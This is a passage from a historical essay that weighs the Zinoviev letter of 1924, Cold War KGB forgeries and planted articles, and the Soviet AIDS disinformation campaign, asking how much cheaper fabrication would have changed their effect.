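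Nobody has proved who leaked the letter. Many people could have, because copies had circulated in Whitehall and among senior officers of the armed forces. FCDO Historians weigh three suspects. J.D. Gregory, a senior Foreign Office official, had speculated in currencies and may have needed money, but seems to have had little interest in politics. Morton and Joseph Ball, an MI5 officer who soon went to work for the Conservatives, had much clearer political motives. According to the Conservative peer and historian Alistair Lexden (2024), a fourth man, the former MI5 officer Donald im Thurn, told Conservative Central Office that the letter existed and got the party treasurer to promise him £10,000. Im Thurn never managed to supply a copy, but the party obtained one without him.

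A committee of MacDonald's cabinet looked into the leak after the election. In its report of 4 November, in The National Archives' *Zinoviev letter* file, the committee found no support for the allegation that a government department was responsible. But it had only a few days, and it warned that important evidence would take time to test.

By 24 October the Foreign Office had drafted a protest to the Soviet government. When officials learned that the *Daily Mail* was about to print the letter, they sent the protest in MacDonald's name, although he was away and had not signed it. Two hours later they gave both the protest and the letter to the press. The *Mail*'s headline the next morning was "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters", and the lines below it reported that the Foreign Office had issued the document. Readers could easily conclude that MacDonald had known of the letter for weeks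 and had protested only because a newspaper forced him to.

### Who wrote it

No original has ever been found. Zinoviev called the entire letter a forgery. He pointed out that it gave the wrong name for his organisation and the wrong title for himself, and that he had been on holiday on the day he supposedly signed it. His denial is weak evidence, since Soviet leaders routinely denied such things whether or not they were true. Bennett gives more weight to archival evidence that Soviet ministers at first did not know what the British protest was about. The Soviet government also wanted the loan, and was holding back its propaganda in Britain to avoid endangering it.

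Bennett thinks the letter was most likely forged by White Russians, exiled opponents of the Bolsheviks who had a forging circle and good contacts in both Moscow and the West. She did not identify the forger in her 1999 report. Lexden quotes a more specific judgement from the Foreign Office research, that a White Russian spy called Ivan Pokrovsky may well have forged the letter and that British intelligence officers in Riga may have known about it. In 1967, three *Sunday Times* journalists had accused two other émigrés, after the widow of one of the émigrés said she had watched the letter being forged in Berlin. She also said the request came from "a person in authority in London", but she was repeating this second-hand, more than 40 years later.

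The British state probably did not forge the letter. Bennett found no evidence of a conspiracy by SIS, MI5 or the Foreign Office as institutions, although she accepts in her Engelsberg Ideas essay, *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, that individual officials' involvement cannot be ruled out. British officials certainly vouched for the letter, circulated it and published it.

### What the forgery took, and what the placement took

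The forger needed to know how the Comintern wrote and what British politicians were arguing about. Judd finds thorough knowledge of both in the text. The letter did not need a convincing signature, because London had only an English text before the election. According to FCDO Historians, SIS received a Russian version only on 12 December, six weeks after the vote. Nobody recorded how long the letter took to write or what it cost, but an émigré who already knew the material would probably have needed only days.

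Forged Soviet documents were also easy to obtain. Judd describes networks on both the Soviet and anti-Soviet sides, as well as fraudsters who sold to any intelligence service or newspaper that would pay. Christian Rakovsky, the Soviet envoy in London, complained in December 1924 that forgery had become an international industry since the war, with a workshop in almost every European capital. (The Marxists Internet Archive has the text in French.) The British accounts agree with him on this point, although he had an interest in calling awkward documents fake.

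Placement took far more, and most of it was work that a forger could not have done or paid for.

| Step | Who did it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | Probably one or two émigrés | Knowledge of Comintern style, and perhaps a few days |
| Getting it to London | An unidentified agent and the SIS station in Riga | An agent whose reports SIS already accepted |
| Vouching for it | SIS headquarters | One sentence, backed by the reputation of a secret service |
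| Leaking it | Unknown | Access to secret papers and contacts in the Conservative Party or the press |
| Printing it | The *Daily Mail*, then other newspapers | Presses and distribution for nearly two million copies a day at the *Mail* alone |
| Confirming it | The Foreign Office | A formal protest to a foreign government |

The only price in the record is the £10,000 that the Conservatives promised im Thurn for help with placing the letter. If the forger had charged as much as £1,000, fabrication would have made up 9% of an £11,000 operation. By the budget formula given earlier, the same money would have paid for only 1.1 such operations if forgery had been free. Even this overstates the saving, because the £11,000 leaves out the *Mail*'s circulation and the government's credibility, which cost the forger nothing.

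The *Mail* shared the letter with its competitors the day before publication, which newspapers rarely do with a scoop. Lexden thinks its editor cared more about hurting Labour than about beating rival papers. The letter therefore got exposure that no campaign could have bought in 1924, when the BBC did not cover the election and people depended on newspapers for political news.

Another story in the *Mail* gives a rough idea of what the official backing added. On 10 October the *Mail* claimed that six cabinet ministers had accepted Russian jewels hidden in chocolates. The story had the same readers and theme as the letter and was at least as lurid, but it had no supporting document or Foreign Office protest, and it did not become the great scandal of the campaign. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two stories also differed in other ways, above all in timing.

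### Whether it decided the election

The reference article *1923 United Kingdom general election* gives the result of the previous election, held less than eleven months earlier. The table lists that result beside the 1924 result.

| Party | Votes, 1923 | Share | Seats | Votes, 1924 | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5,286,159 | 38.0% | 258 | 7,854,523 | 46.8% | 412 |
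| Labour | 4,267,831 | 30.7% | 191 | 5,489,087 | 33.3% | 151 |
| Liberal | 4,129,922 | 29.7% | 158 | 2,928,737 | 17.8% | 40 |

Labour gained 1.2 million votes in the election that the letter supposedly caused it to lose. Some of the increase came from standing in 87 more constituencies, and some from turnout rising from 71% to 77%. Still, the increase suggests that Labour's supporters did not desert it in a panic.

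Labour still lost 40 seats because the Liberal vote collapsed, which mostly benefited the Conservatives. In a hypothetical constituency, Labour wins in 1923 with 38% of the vote, against 34% for the Conservative and 28% for the Liberal. If the Liberal share then falls to 13% and most of the lost votes go to the Conservative, Labour can rise to 40% and still lose to a Conservative on 47%.

If the letter affected the result, it therefore probably did so by frightening Liberal voters into supporting the Conservatives. Lexden thinks it helped to do this, but these voters had other reasons to switch. Their party had put Labour into office, which made it a poor choice for anyone afraid of socialism. The Conservatives had beaten Liberal candidates soundly in by-elections earlier in 1924, and they had recovered from their split over free trade, the issue on which they had lost the 1923 election.

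The size of the Conservative victory makes it even harder to attribute to the letter. The party needed 308 seats for a majority and won 412, so the letter could have decided the majority only if it accounted for at least 105 of the 154 seats the party gained. If the letter had moved 2% of all voters from the Liberals to the Conservatives, a much larger effect than most modern studies of campaigning find, it would have added about 333,000 votes, or 13% of the increase in the Conservative vote. That could have changed the result in some close contests, but not which party formed the government.

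There were no opinion polls to show how people intended to vote as of 24 October. Papers Past's *The Last Lap*, a London cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper, described large numbers of voters as undecided on 21 October, with Labour and the Conservatives equally confident of gains. Brokers on the London Stock Exchange were betting on how many seats each party would win, and The Spectator's *Financial Notes* (1924) recorded that in the week before the vote the City thought a Conservative victory probable. The historian Laura Beers notes that this market underestimated the swing against Labour. A late shock such as the letter would produce that error, but the market made the same mistake in 1931, and The Spectator's *Financial Notes* (1923) judged it about as wrong in 1923 as it had ever been, so the letter is not needed to explain its error in 1924.

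Historians mostly agree that the letter did not decide the election. Bennett writes that the Conservatives "were always going to win", and Judd thinks the letter had some influence but was very unlikely to have been decisive. MacDonald was furious about how his opponents had used it, but he did not blame it for his defeat.

Little in the letter was new to the public, either. Conservatives had been linking Labour to the Bolsheviks since 1919, and in the 1924 campaign they distributed 36 million leaflets, or about 1.7 for every registered voter. Many of these attacked the Russian treaties or warned of communism. Demand for such a story was high, and similar material was already plentiful. The letter added apparent proof from an official source, when Labour had almost no time to answer.

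### Labour's distrust and relations with Moscow

The letter probably had a more lasting effect on the Labour Party, which survived it. Some of MacDonald's colleagues wanted to attack the intelligence services at once, and two ministers offered to "blow up" the Foreign Office if that would end the spy system. MacDonald refused, partly because he thought discrediting the civil service would do lasting damage. Labour politicians have still brought up the letter in every decade since, and the government has held two major inquiries into it, in the late 1960s and the late 1990s.

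This distrust came from Labour supporters' anger at British officials, whom they suspected of using a forgery against an elected government. The letter's text had little to do with it, because supporters never believed that they were taking orders from Zinoviev. Their suspicion of officials had some basis. *‘Implacable Enemies’?*, a study of Labour and the intelligence services in the 1920s, documents two other cases, one before 1924 and one after, in which a few intelligence officials leaked sensitive information to discredit Labour figures.

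The affair also gave Labour what the historian Robert Rhodes James called "a magnificent excuse for failure and defeat". A.J.P. Taylor thought that blaming foul play let the party put off reforms it needed. If Taylor was right, the letter harmed Labour partly because the party overestimated the letter's effect.

The letter's contribution to Labour's later suspicion of the intelligence agencies is harder to judge. In *The idea that the UK’s intelligence agencies have an anti-Labour bias* (2021), Lomas traces that suspicion from 1924 through Harold Wilson's claims of an MI5 plot in the 1970s to Labour's 1983 manifesto, which called for parliamentary oversight of the agencies. Pressure from Labour then helped bring about the laws of 1989 and 1994 that gave the agencies a basis in statute. But Lomas considers the belief in a general anti-Labour bias false, and notes that Clement Attlee's government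 worked closely with MI5 after 1945. Wilson's suspicions and the American intelligence scandals of the 1970s would have given Labour reasons for reform even without the forged letter.

The new Conservative government abandoned the treaties with Moscow on 21 November 1924, but it had campaigned against them and would very likely have dropped them without the letter. The letter may still have made relations worse. A British trade union delegation telegraphed from Moscow that November that the affair had made a "bad impression" there, according to the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter*, a guide to documents from the period. The journalists who investigated the case in 1967 thought the damage to relations was the letter's main effect, because it hardened British attitudes just as the Soviet Union was becoming easier to deal with. Britain broke off relations in 1927, but by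 then the general strike of 1926 had given Conservatives a new reason to demand it.

### A thousand more letters, or a better one

Would cheaper forgery have achieved more in 1924? A thousand additional letters would probably have added little and might have ruined the one that worked. The newspapers were already full of the story, and only four days remained. SIS could vouch for one letter without checking it, but a flood of them would have made somebody ask where they came from. Suppose that each letter had a 5% chance of exposure before polling day, and that exposing one would discredit the rest. The chance that n letters all survive is then

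0.95^n,

which is 95% for one letter, 36% for 20 and practically zero for 1,000.

Producing more forgeries could also have helped by making it more likely that a suitable one was in circulation when an opportunity came. The letter's timing was partly luck, which the leakers then exploited. It left Riga six days before the government fell, so its author may have been aiming at the treaties rather than an election not yet called. But Europe's forgers seem to have been producing enough documents for this by 1924, and the leakers could not have used many more on the same occasion.

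A better forgery would have had a similarly limited effect. Zinoviev listed the letter's mistakes two days before the vote, and the Conservatives still won easily. Correcting those mistakes would mainly have deprived Labour of arguments, and Labour's vote rose anyway. Quality did matter earlier, because SIS might have rejected a text that sounded nothing like the Comintern. A language model could now supply that style to people who have never read a Comintern document, so many more people could attempt such a letter. The émigrés could already imitate the style in 1924, and making the letter more convincing than SIS required would have added little.

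Small changes in placement could have mattered much more. If SIS had marked the letter as unverified, the Foreign Office would have had good reason to hold back its protest, and the *Mail* would have had to print the text on its own authority. If the leak had come a week later, it would have missed the election, which people who release AI fakes just before a vote also try to avoid. In either case, the same letter might have ended up as a minor entry in *Anti-Soviet Forgeries*, a 1927 pamphlet that collected such documents.

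## KGB forgeries and planted articles in the Cold War

Whoever forged the Zinoviev letter depended on lucky timing in British politics, but after the Second World War the Soviet Union tried to rely less on luck. The KGB, its security and foreign intelligence service, had a department called Service A that planned disinformation and made forgeries full time. Allied services, above all those of Czechoslovakia and East Germany, did similar work. Together these services produced false material for decades, so their record is better evidence than a single letter of what a larger supply can achieve.

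### How the KGB made and placed a forgery

The US State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983), a study of forgeries that had come to light, describes how the KGB produced them. Proposals came from Moscow or from a KGB residency, the service's station in a foreign country. Sensitive ones needed approval from the KGB's leaders or the Communist Party's Central Committee. Specialists then prepared the document, and the residency controlled its release.

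A proposal usually started from an existing grievance. Ladislav Bittman, who helped run the Czechoslovak disinformation department before he defected in 1968, told Thomas Rid that successful disinformation had to "at least partially respond to reality, or at least accepted views" (Rid, 2020, *Active Measures*). He learned to mix accurate details with forged ones. Some operations contained almost nothing false. In 1960 the KGB compiled a pamphlet about real lynchings in the United States and distributed it in more than a dozen African countries. The KGB invented only the publisher, a supposed group of African American activists.

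Forgers also needed something genuine to copy, so the KGB collected American forms, letters and signatures. It released forgeries as photocopies, which hide the joins between a real letterhead and signature and the false text. One 1982 forgery began as a circular from a New Orleans company that found jobs for pilots. The forgers kept the letterhead and signature but replaced the text with a letter to the South African Air Force about recruiting helicopter pilots. This can't have taken long once they had the circular. Several African newspapers printed the letter.

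The forgeries were often written in poor English. A supposed American military memo used the British spelling "manoeuvre", and a supposed Pentagon press release called Brazil "Brazilia", its Russian name. A language model would remove such mistakes, but the State Department observes that the intended readers might not have noticed them, especially where few people spoke English. The mistakes mainly helped the American officials who exposed the forgeries.

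The KGB usually released a forgery by posting it to a newspaper without a return address. In a covering letter, the supposed sender might claim to be outraged by the contents and too frightened to sign. The KGB preferred non-communist newspapers because few people trusted communist ones. Even a tiny item was enough, according to *KGB's Attempt at Political Forgery*, a 1985 press column, because the pro-Soviet press could then repeat it as a well-known fact.

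The State Department found that many forgeries meant for the press were never published uncritically, except in openly pro-communist papers. In January 1982 someone tried to get Athens newspapers to publish a forged letter alluding to a possible military coup in Greece. The only result was an article, weeks later, that called the letter the probable work of a foreign intelligence service. An Italian news agency exposed a forged memo that blamed NATO exercises for air crashes.

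Planting articles was easier where newspapers were short of material. *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* (Cull, Gatov and colleagues, 2017) reports that in Nigeria in the 1980s, local freelancers put their names to articles by Soviet-bloc writers. Provincial newspapers kept releases from the Soviet agency Novosti to fill empty space, usually without naming the source. Supplying text for free got more of it published because it saved editors money. But free material was not always used. According to a Time article preserved in the CIA's *Time Magazine Article "The Propaganda Sweepstakes"* (1981), Moscow gave Kenya's new news agency equipment in 1963 for receiving bulletins from TASS, the Soviet state news agency. The Kenyans soon used it to receive Reuters as well, and a former Kenyan journalist recalled that the TASS reports arrived days later, too late to use.

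### Forgeries for a few readers

Some forgeries were never meant for newspapers. The KGB called operations that stayed out of public view "silent" measures. During the Falklands war of 1982, the fake press release with the word "Brazilia" circulated among Latin American diplomats in Washington. It quoted the US defence secretary insulting Argentina. Another forgery, about American and Israeli plans to invade Lebanon, circulated in Arab countries that autumn.

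A private forgery doesn't need a journalist to accept it, and journalists can't check it. Its supposed author may never learn that it exists, and so can't deny it. Rid thinks this can make a private forgery more effective than a published one. In the formula from the first section, exposure is tiny, but the effect on each reader could be large if the reader is a minister. Extra copies or stories add little, but a more convincing document might add a good deal, particularly if the minister has advisers who know what American paperwork looks like.

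Almost nothing is known about how well these forgeries worked. A government had more reason to show a document to the American embassy if it doubted that the document was real, so failures are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

### Staff, money and the number of forgeries

Most published estimates of the effort go back to a study that the CIA gave the US House Intelligence Committee in February 1980. U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980) summarised the study. Newsweek published further figures the next year, in an article preserved in the CIA's *Newsweek Article Entitled "The Soviets' Dirty-Tricks Squad" of 23 November 1981* (1981). According to an internal memo in the same document, Newsweek took nearly everything from the committee's hearings, so the two articles are not independent.

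| Estimate | What it covers | Does it separate fabrication from distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 staff and $50 million a year | Service A | Partly, but Service A also handled rumours and planted articles |
| Up to 50 technicians | The KGB's forgery squad | Yes, but it gives no cost |
| $200 million in 1979 | Special campaigns to isolate the United States | No |
| $3 billion a year | The whole Soviet propaganda apparatus | No |
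| 4 or 5 a year | Major forgeries of US documents | Counts forgeries, not their cost |

The two figures of 50 may be the same estimate, which one magazine applied to all of Service A and the other only to its forgers. The $50 million must have covered more than forging documents, because divided among five major forgeries it would come to $10 million each, far more than it would cost to forge a few photocopied pages.

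The spending figures are also hard to check. Brian Freemantle's book *KGB*, published in 1982, listed American estimates that the Soviets had spent $100 million on their campaign against the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, and another $100 million on a campaign against NATO's nuclear missiles. William Casey, then director of the CIA, sent his deputy a memo about the book asking where the numbers came from and how anyone had arrived at them (Casey, 1982). Two years later he told guests at a party that the Soviets had spent "on the order of $100 million" against the neutron bomb.

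Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that fabrication was a small part of the cost. The $50 million for Service A is about 1.7% of $3 billion. By the budget formula, if all of its work had been free, the same budget would have paid for only 1.02 times as much activity. But $3 billion is too broad a total, because it included $700 million for Radio Moscow's foreign service and $550 million for TASS, both of which mostly carried ordinary propaganda. If the $200 million for special campaigns is the better total, and if it included Service A, the share rises to 25% and the multiple to 1.33. Both calculations count all of Service A's work as fabrication, including placement, so they probably overstate fabrication's share.

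Counts of forgeries differ mainly because they cover different things. In 1961 American officials told the Senate about 31 communist forgeries, according to the State Department, or 32 found over four years, according to Cull and colleagues. According to Rocky Flats Facts' *Soviet Covert Action*, a blogger's summary of the 1980 hearings, Bittman testified that his own department carried out 115 active measures, most of them forgeries. Late in life he told Rid that Cold War disinformation operations numbered more than ten thousand, but this was a retired officer's estimate and covered far more than forgeries.

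American counts of Soviet forgeries include only those that American officials noticed. The CIA told Congress that Soviet "dirty tricks" had stopped for four years in the mid-1970s, but the State Department says the most famous forgery first appeared in March 1975.

### The field manual FM 30-31B

That forgery was a supposed 1970 US Army field manual, numbered FM 30-31B, with a top-secret stamp and the forged signature of General William Westmoreland. It instructed American intelligence officers to penetrate the services of friendly countries and to manipulate left-wing groups into violence so that the local government would crack down on the left.

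A Turkish newspaper mentioned the manual first. Someone then tried to pass a copy to President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, with a letter from a supposed member of an American group opposed to military involvement abroad. The attempt led to the manual being exposed as a forgery, but it stayed in use.

In 1978 the Red Brigades, an Italian far-left group, kidnapped and murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro. Soviet media began hinting at American involvement within days of the kidnapping, but the CIA study found that these hints had little success without proof. A Spanish communist with links to Soviet and Cuban intelligence then published an article in two Madrid newspapers that cited the manual as evidence of American involvement. Newspapers across Europe, especially in Italy, reprinted excerpts.

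The accusation had hardly changed, so the manual probably explains much of the extra coverage. The *Daily Mail*'s two stories in 1924 differed in a similar way, since the one about Russian jewels had no document and did not spread. But the CIA itself made the comparison of coverage before and after the manual appeared in Spain, and nobody measured what Italian readers believed.

At the 1980 hearing, Representative Les Aspin doubted that the manual could convince anyone that Americans were behind a communist group. A CIA officer, testifying under the alias Martin Portman, replied that it was convincing many people, including some in Western countries. His colleague James Benjamin had put Aspin's question to an Italian lawyer, who told him that many Italians already believed the far right secretly ran the Red Brigades with CIA money. Benjamin said the Soviets had only to provide the documentary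 basis. The forgery was therefore useful because it met a specific demand for evidence to support a theory that many Italians already held.

The forged manual's quality mattered up to a point. John McMahon, the CIA's head of operations, said people accepted it at face value because it looked real. An expert could spot one mistake, though, because it was marked top secret and the army never classified field manuals that highly. A perfect version might have survived expert scrutiny for longer, but newspapers kept citing the flawed one even after it was exposed. In January 1982 it appeared in a Maltese newspaper with ties to the government.

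Another forgery, a doctored American war plan that seemed to list nuclear targets in Western Europe, lasted even longer. It first appeared in a Norwegian magazine in 1967 and had resurfaced more than 20 times by 1983, despite being repeatedly exposed as a fake. In 1982 Finland's largest newspaper printed a letter from three doctors who believed the plan was real and had no known communist links. Using a forgery 20 times cuts the cost of making it to a twentieth per use, so fabrication already cost little per use for forgeries that could be recycled like this.

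### Threats to Olympic athletes in 1984

In May 1984 the Soviet Union announced that it would boycott the Los Angeles Olympics, blaming poor security. In early July, national Olympic committees in Asia and Africa began receiving racist leaflets, signed in the name of the Ku Klux Klan, that threatened to shoot or hang their athletes. The CIA's *Alleged KKK Death Threats to Third World Olympic Athletes* (1984) lists eleven recipients, including China, Japan, South Korea, Zimbabwe and Senegal.

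The CIA quickly suspected Moscow. The writer made mistakes that a native English speaker would not and put a hyphen in the Klan's name. The leaflets went to the committees' correct addresses, including post office boxes, which the Klan would have had trouble finding. None of the pro-Soviet African and Asian countries that were already boycotting the Games had received one. The best evidence came from an FBI source inside the KGB who had worked on the leaflets, according to Sports Illustrated's *Past Interference* (2020). The Active Measures Working Group, a US government committee set up to counter Soviet propaganda, helped expose the hoax without revealing the source's identity.

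No team is known to have stayed away from the 1984 Olympics because of the letters. In a speech during the Games, Attorney General William French Smith said that none of the countries that received them had given in (Barbash, 1984, *U.S. Ties 'Klan' Olympic Hate Mail to KGB*). By then the government had counted 20 countries whose athletes the letters threatened. Some African countries were absent for other reasons.

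| Absent country | Reason |
|---|---|
| Angola | Solidarity with the Soviet Union |
| Ethiopia | Ties to the Soviet Union, and an English rugby tour of South Africa |
| Libya | The United States refused entry to three journalists in its delegation |
| Upper Volta | The same rugby tour |

Sports Illustrated leaves out Upper Volta, and *1984 Summer Olympics boycott*, a copy of an encyclopedia article on doc.surf, gives the rugby tour as a reason.

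The KGB's forged Klan leaflets failed to keep African athletes away from the Los Angeles Olympics, even though they cost little to produce and post, and the people they were meant to frighten opened the envelopes. The threat was also believable, since the Klan really was a violent racist organisation. But the recipients had wanted to take part in the Olympics for years, and they had several weeks to ask whether the threats were real. Anita DeFrantz, a vice president of the organising committee, telephoned African sports officials to assure them that their athletes would be safe. The forgery could not make the recipients want to stay at home, and cheaper forgery would not have changed that.

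The leaflets' second aim was to damage the reputation of the United States. TASS spread the story and linked the Klan to the Reagan administration. Jacoby (1984) interviewed Roy Godson of Georgetown University for *Soviets Spend Billions on Disinformation*, and Godson agreed that people around the world accepted the letters as genuine because they already thought the Klan capable of such threats. That is plausible, but Godson had no measurements, and people who already thought badly of the Klan may not have thought any worse of America after the leaflets.

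### Thousands of articles in Indian newspapers

India is the clearest case of the KGB planting material in large volume. The evidence comes from Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who secretly made notes on the files and brought them to Britain in 1992. *Pages from the Book 'The Mitrokhin Archive II'* (Andrew and Mitrokhin, 2005) describes India as the Third World country on which the KGB came to spend the most effort.

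By 1973 the KGB had ten Indian newspapers and a press agency on its payroll, and it claimed to have planted 3,789 articles in 1972, according to extracts in Outlook India's *Indira's Foreign Hand*. Outlook India's *Those Hollow Russian Dolls* reports that the count peaked at 5,510 in 1975, or about fifteen articles a day. Most of these were probably articles with a hidden sponsor rather than forgeries like FM 30-31B, and many may have been accurate.

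These are the KGB's own claims, and its officers had an incentive to exaggerate. *KGB records show how spies penetrated the heart of India*, a press report on the notes, describes the 1975 articles as "inspired", which could mean anything from supplying a complete text to making an informal suggestion. An officer might also have counted a story from the press agency that ran in 20 newspapers as either one article or 20.

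The articles also appeared when Indian politics already favoured Moscow. India signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in August 1971 and fought Pakistan that December, when the United States sided with Pakistan. Indians therefore had reasons to resent America in 1972 apart from anything the KGB published. Robert Goheen, a former US ambassador to India, thought the Soviet Union's good image there owed much to its record over more than 30 years.

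In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, whom the KGB supported, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Editors therefore had strong reasons to print friendly material and avoid critical material in the year when the number of planted articles reached its record. The KGB also had an unusually good supply of articles and unusually good access to newspapers that year.

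Gandhi called an election for March 1977, and the KGB expected her to win. Its Delhi residency largely disregarded reports that she might lose even her own constituency. Janata, an alliance of non-communist opponents, took 40% of the vote to her party's 35%, and Morarji Desai, a politician the KGB detested, became prime minister. Andrew and Mitrokhin write that after Gandhi returned to power in 1980, her relations with Moscow were never quite as warm as before.

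Gandhi, the KGB's preferred candidate, lost despite thousands of planted articles a year, but this does not prove that the articles had no effect. Many probably concerned America or Pakistan rather than Gandhi, and she might have lost by more without them. Voters could also judge her by the emergency itself. The KGB's many Indian contacts did not even warn it that she was losing. An agency may find it harder to learn what the public thinks when it pays people to write what it wants to read.

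### What the archives can prove

Historians disagree about how much Soviet operations achieved. Cull and colleagues credit them with several real effects. In one case, a leftist Indian weekly falsely called George Griffin, an American diplomat, a CIA agent in the 1960s. An Indian news service later accused him of trying to sabotage Gandhi's aircraft, and in June 1981 a Soviet newspaper printed a letter, supposedly from him, threatening an Indian journalist. The next month Gandhi let it be known that Griffin's planned posting to Delhi would be "too contentious", and Washington withdrew it. Because Gandhi made an identifiable decision that matched the accusations, this is good evidence that they had influence, but it is weaker evidence that the letter itself did, since it followed years of similar stories.

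Two other cases are less certain. In 1970 guerrillas in Uruguay killed Daniel Mitrione, an American aid official, citing *Who's Who in the CIA* as justification. The book, produced by the East German and Czechoslovak services, listed real CIA officers alongside other people. But Mitrione was advising the Uruguayan police, which gave the guerrillas their own reason to hate him. Cull and colleagues also say that Soviet rumours of American involvement in the 1979 attack on the Grand Mosque in Mecca led to a deadly assault on the US embassy in Pakistan. Newsweek had earlier reported that Soviet diplomats spread rumours about both events, but did not blame them for the assault.

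Other writers think the services overrated their own work. *India and the KGB*, a reposted extract from Andrew and Mitrokhin's book, says that KGB headquarters considerably exaggerated the significance of its Indian operations and overestimated its ability to manipulate opinion there. Rid considers some active measures highly effective, including an East German operation that helped West Germany's chancellor survive a confidence vote in 1972, but he warns against overstating the effects of such campaigns. The 1972 case is weak evidence about the effects of forgery, since historians usually attribute the result to bribery.

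Western agencies could gain from exaggeration too. The CIA's 1980 study reached Congress during a debate about giving the agency more freedom to run its own covert operations. Both sides also described the Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb as a success. The campaign relied on demonstrations, front groups and newspaper articles, and President Jimmy Carter decided in 1978 not to produce the weapon. A Hungarian communist official called the campaign one of the most successful since the war, and Casey credited it with changing Carter's mind. Ferran's *Inside a '$100 Million' Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* also quotes Robert Gates, who worked for Carter's National Security Council. Gates thought that Carter saw the bomb as a political liability that no ally wanted on its soil, and that Soviet propaganda had shaped this view only "to some extent". Gates's more modest account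 is easier to believe, because many Europeans opposed the bomb for their own reasons.

Historians cannot settle such arguments with the Mitrokhin notes. In a statement reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation (2005), the British government acknowledged that the notes included no original KGB documents or copies and had "no direct evidential value", although they produced thousands of useful leads. Even the original KGB files would mostly record what officers told their superiors. They could prove that the KGB paid a newspaper or approved a forgery, and a surviving copy of the newspaper could prove that the article appeared. To show influence, historians need records from the people the KGB targeted, such as an Indian government file explaining why Gandhi objected to Griffin.

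## The KGB's story that the United States made AIDS

Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and two years later researchers traced it to a virus, later named HIV. The virus descends from similar ones in African apes and monkeys. Its most widespread form passed from chimpanzees to people in Cameroon in about 1908 and reached the United States in about 1969. Nobody knew those dates in the 1980s, when the KGB claimed that American military scientists had made the virus at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland.

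Many writers treat this campaign as one of the KGB's great successes. It is unusually well documented because some of the KGB's messages about it survived in the archives of its Bulgarian allies. The messages show clearly what the KGB wanted and how far the story spread, but they give much less evidence of how many people it convinced.

### From a letter in Delhi to the *CBS Evening News*

The story first appeared in July 1983 in *Patriot*, a Delhi newspaper that the KGB had reputedly founded as an outlet for disinformation. The paper printed it as a letter from New York by an unnamed "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The writer claimed that American experts had collected dangerous viruses in Africa and Latin America, analysed them at Fort Detrick and so produced AIDS, and that they now planned to experiment in Pakistan, next door to India. The Pakistan claim built on a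 successful earlier story. In 1982 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* had accused an American-run research centre in Lahore of breeding disease-carrying mosquitoes, and the uproar forced its director to leave Pakistan, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*.

The 1983 letter caused no such uproar. *Disinformation squared* (Geissler and Sprinkle, 2013) recounts that it was so obscure that three years later journalists doubted it had ever existed. A reporter from *The Times of India* asked *Patriot*'s editor for a copy and never got one, and the London *Sunday Telegraph* reported that the paper had not printed it. The American embassy in Delhi eventually found a copy with a handwritten date of 16 July, though other accounts give 17 July.

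The KGB took the story up again two years later, asking Bulgarian state security in a telegram of 7 September 1985 for help with active measures about AIDS. The historians Douglas Selvage and Christopher Nehring published a translation of the telegram in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*. The measures were meant to persuade people abroad that AIDS came from secret American experiments with biological weapons that had "spun out of control". As evidence, the KGB cited reports in the Indian press, which very probably meant its own letter. On 30 October *Literaturnaya Gazeta* also publicly cited the Indian press, 27 months after *Patriot* had printed the letter.

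The most elaborate version came from Jakob Segal, a retired biology professor in East Berlin who held Soviet citizenship. Segal argued that HIV combined visna, a sheep virus, with HTLV-1, a human virus. He believed that the two could not have combined naturally, so scientists at Fort Detrick must have joined them in 1977. In his account, the scientists then tested the new virus on prisoners who volunteered in return for their freedom, and some of these men carried it to New York.

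Virologists could easily find errors in this theory. Viruses do exchange genetic material in nature. Scientists had not worked out the genetic sequences of visna and HTLV-1 until the early 1980s, so they could hardly have spliced them together in 1977. Stored samples from patients who had died before genetic engineering existed also showed signs of HIV. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet Union's leading AIDS expert, rejected the theory too. But few newspaper readers could have checked any of this, and Segal was a real professor who gave interviews under his own name.

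In August and September 1986 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly poorer countries that belonged to neither Cold War bloc, held a summit in Harare, Zimbabwe. Delegates and journalists received a brochure containing a study by Segal and his wife, Lilli, titled "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA". Western scientists were by then arguing, correctly, that the virus had come from Africa. In The MIT Press Reader's interview *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020), Selvage explains that many Africans took this as an attempt to blame them for the disease and welcomed another explanation.

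On 26 October 1986 the *Sunday Express*, a right-wing British tabloid, published Segal's claims. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) called this the campaign's "big break", because readers abroad respected Western newspapers and nobody would have suspected this one of sympathizing with Moscow. A major wire service picked up the story within hours. On 30 March 1987 the *CBS Evening News* reported the Soviet accusations without a response from the US government. Selvage says the KGB was pleased to see foreign journalists repeating the claims without prompting.

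According to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, the story had appeared in 13 countries by the end of 1985, and the total rose to 50 in 1986 and 80 by July 1987, in more than 30 languages. These totals count each country once, whether its largest newspaper put the story on the front page or a small one mentioned it in passing. Australia was one of the 80. Lewis, in *What a Soviet AIDS campaign tells us about disinformation strategies*, traces the story there to a brief item on page 4 of *The Canberra Times* and a longer article in a student newspaper, which had adapted it from a left-wing West German daily.

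### The name "Denver" and the dispute over the Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's security service, called its part in the campaign Operation Denver and registered the name on 17 July 1986. The reason for the name is unknown, but Selvage guesses that an officer heard "Detrick" and thought of Denver, which Germans knew from *Denver-Clan*, the West German title of the American television series *Dynasty*.

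Most online sources call the campaign "Operation Infektion", and *The New York Times* used that name for a series of videos. The name comes from Günter Bohnsack, a former Stasi officer whose office was not directly involved. Selvage and Nehring did not find the name in the East German or Bulgarian files on AIDS.

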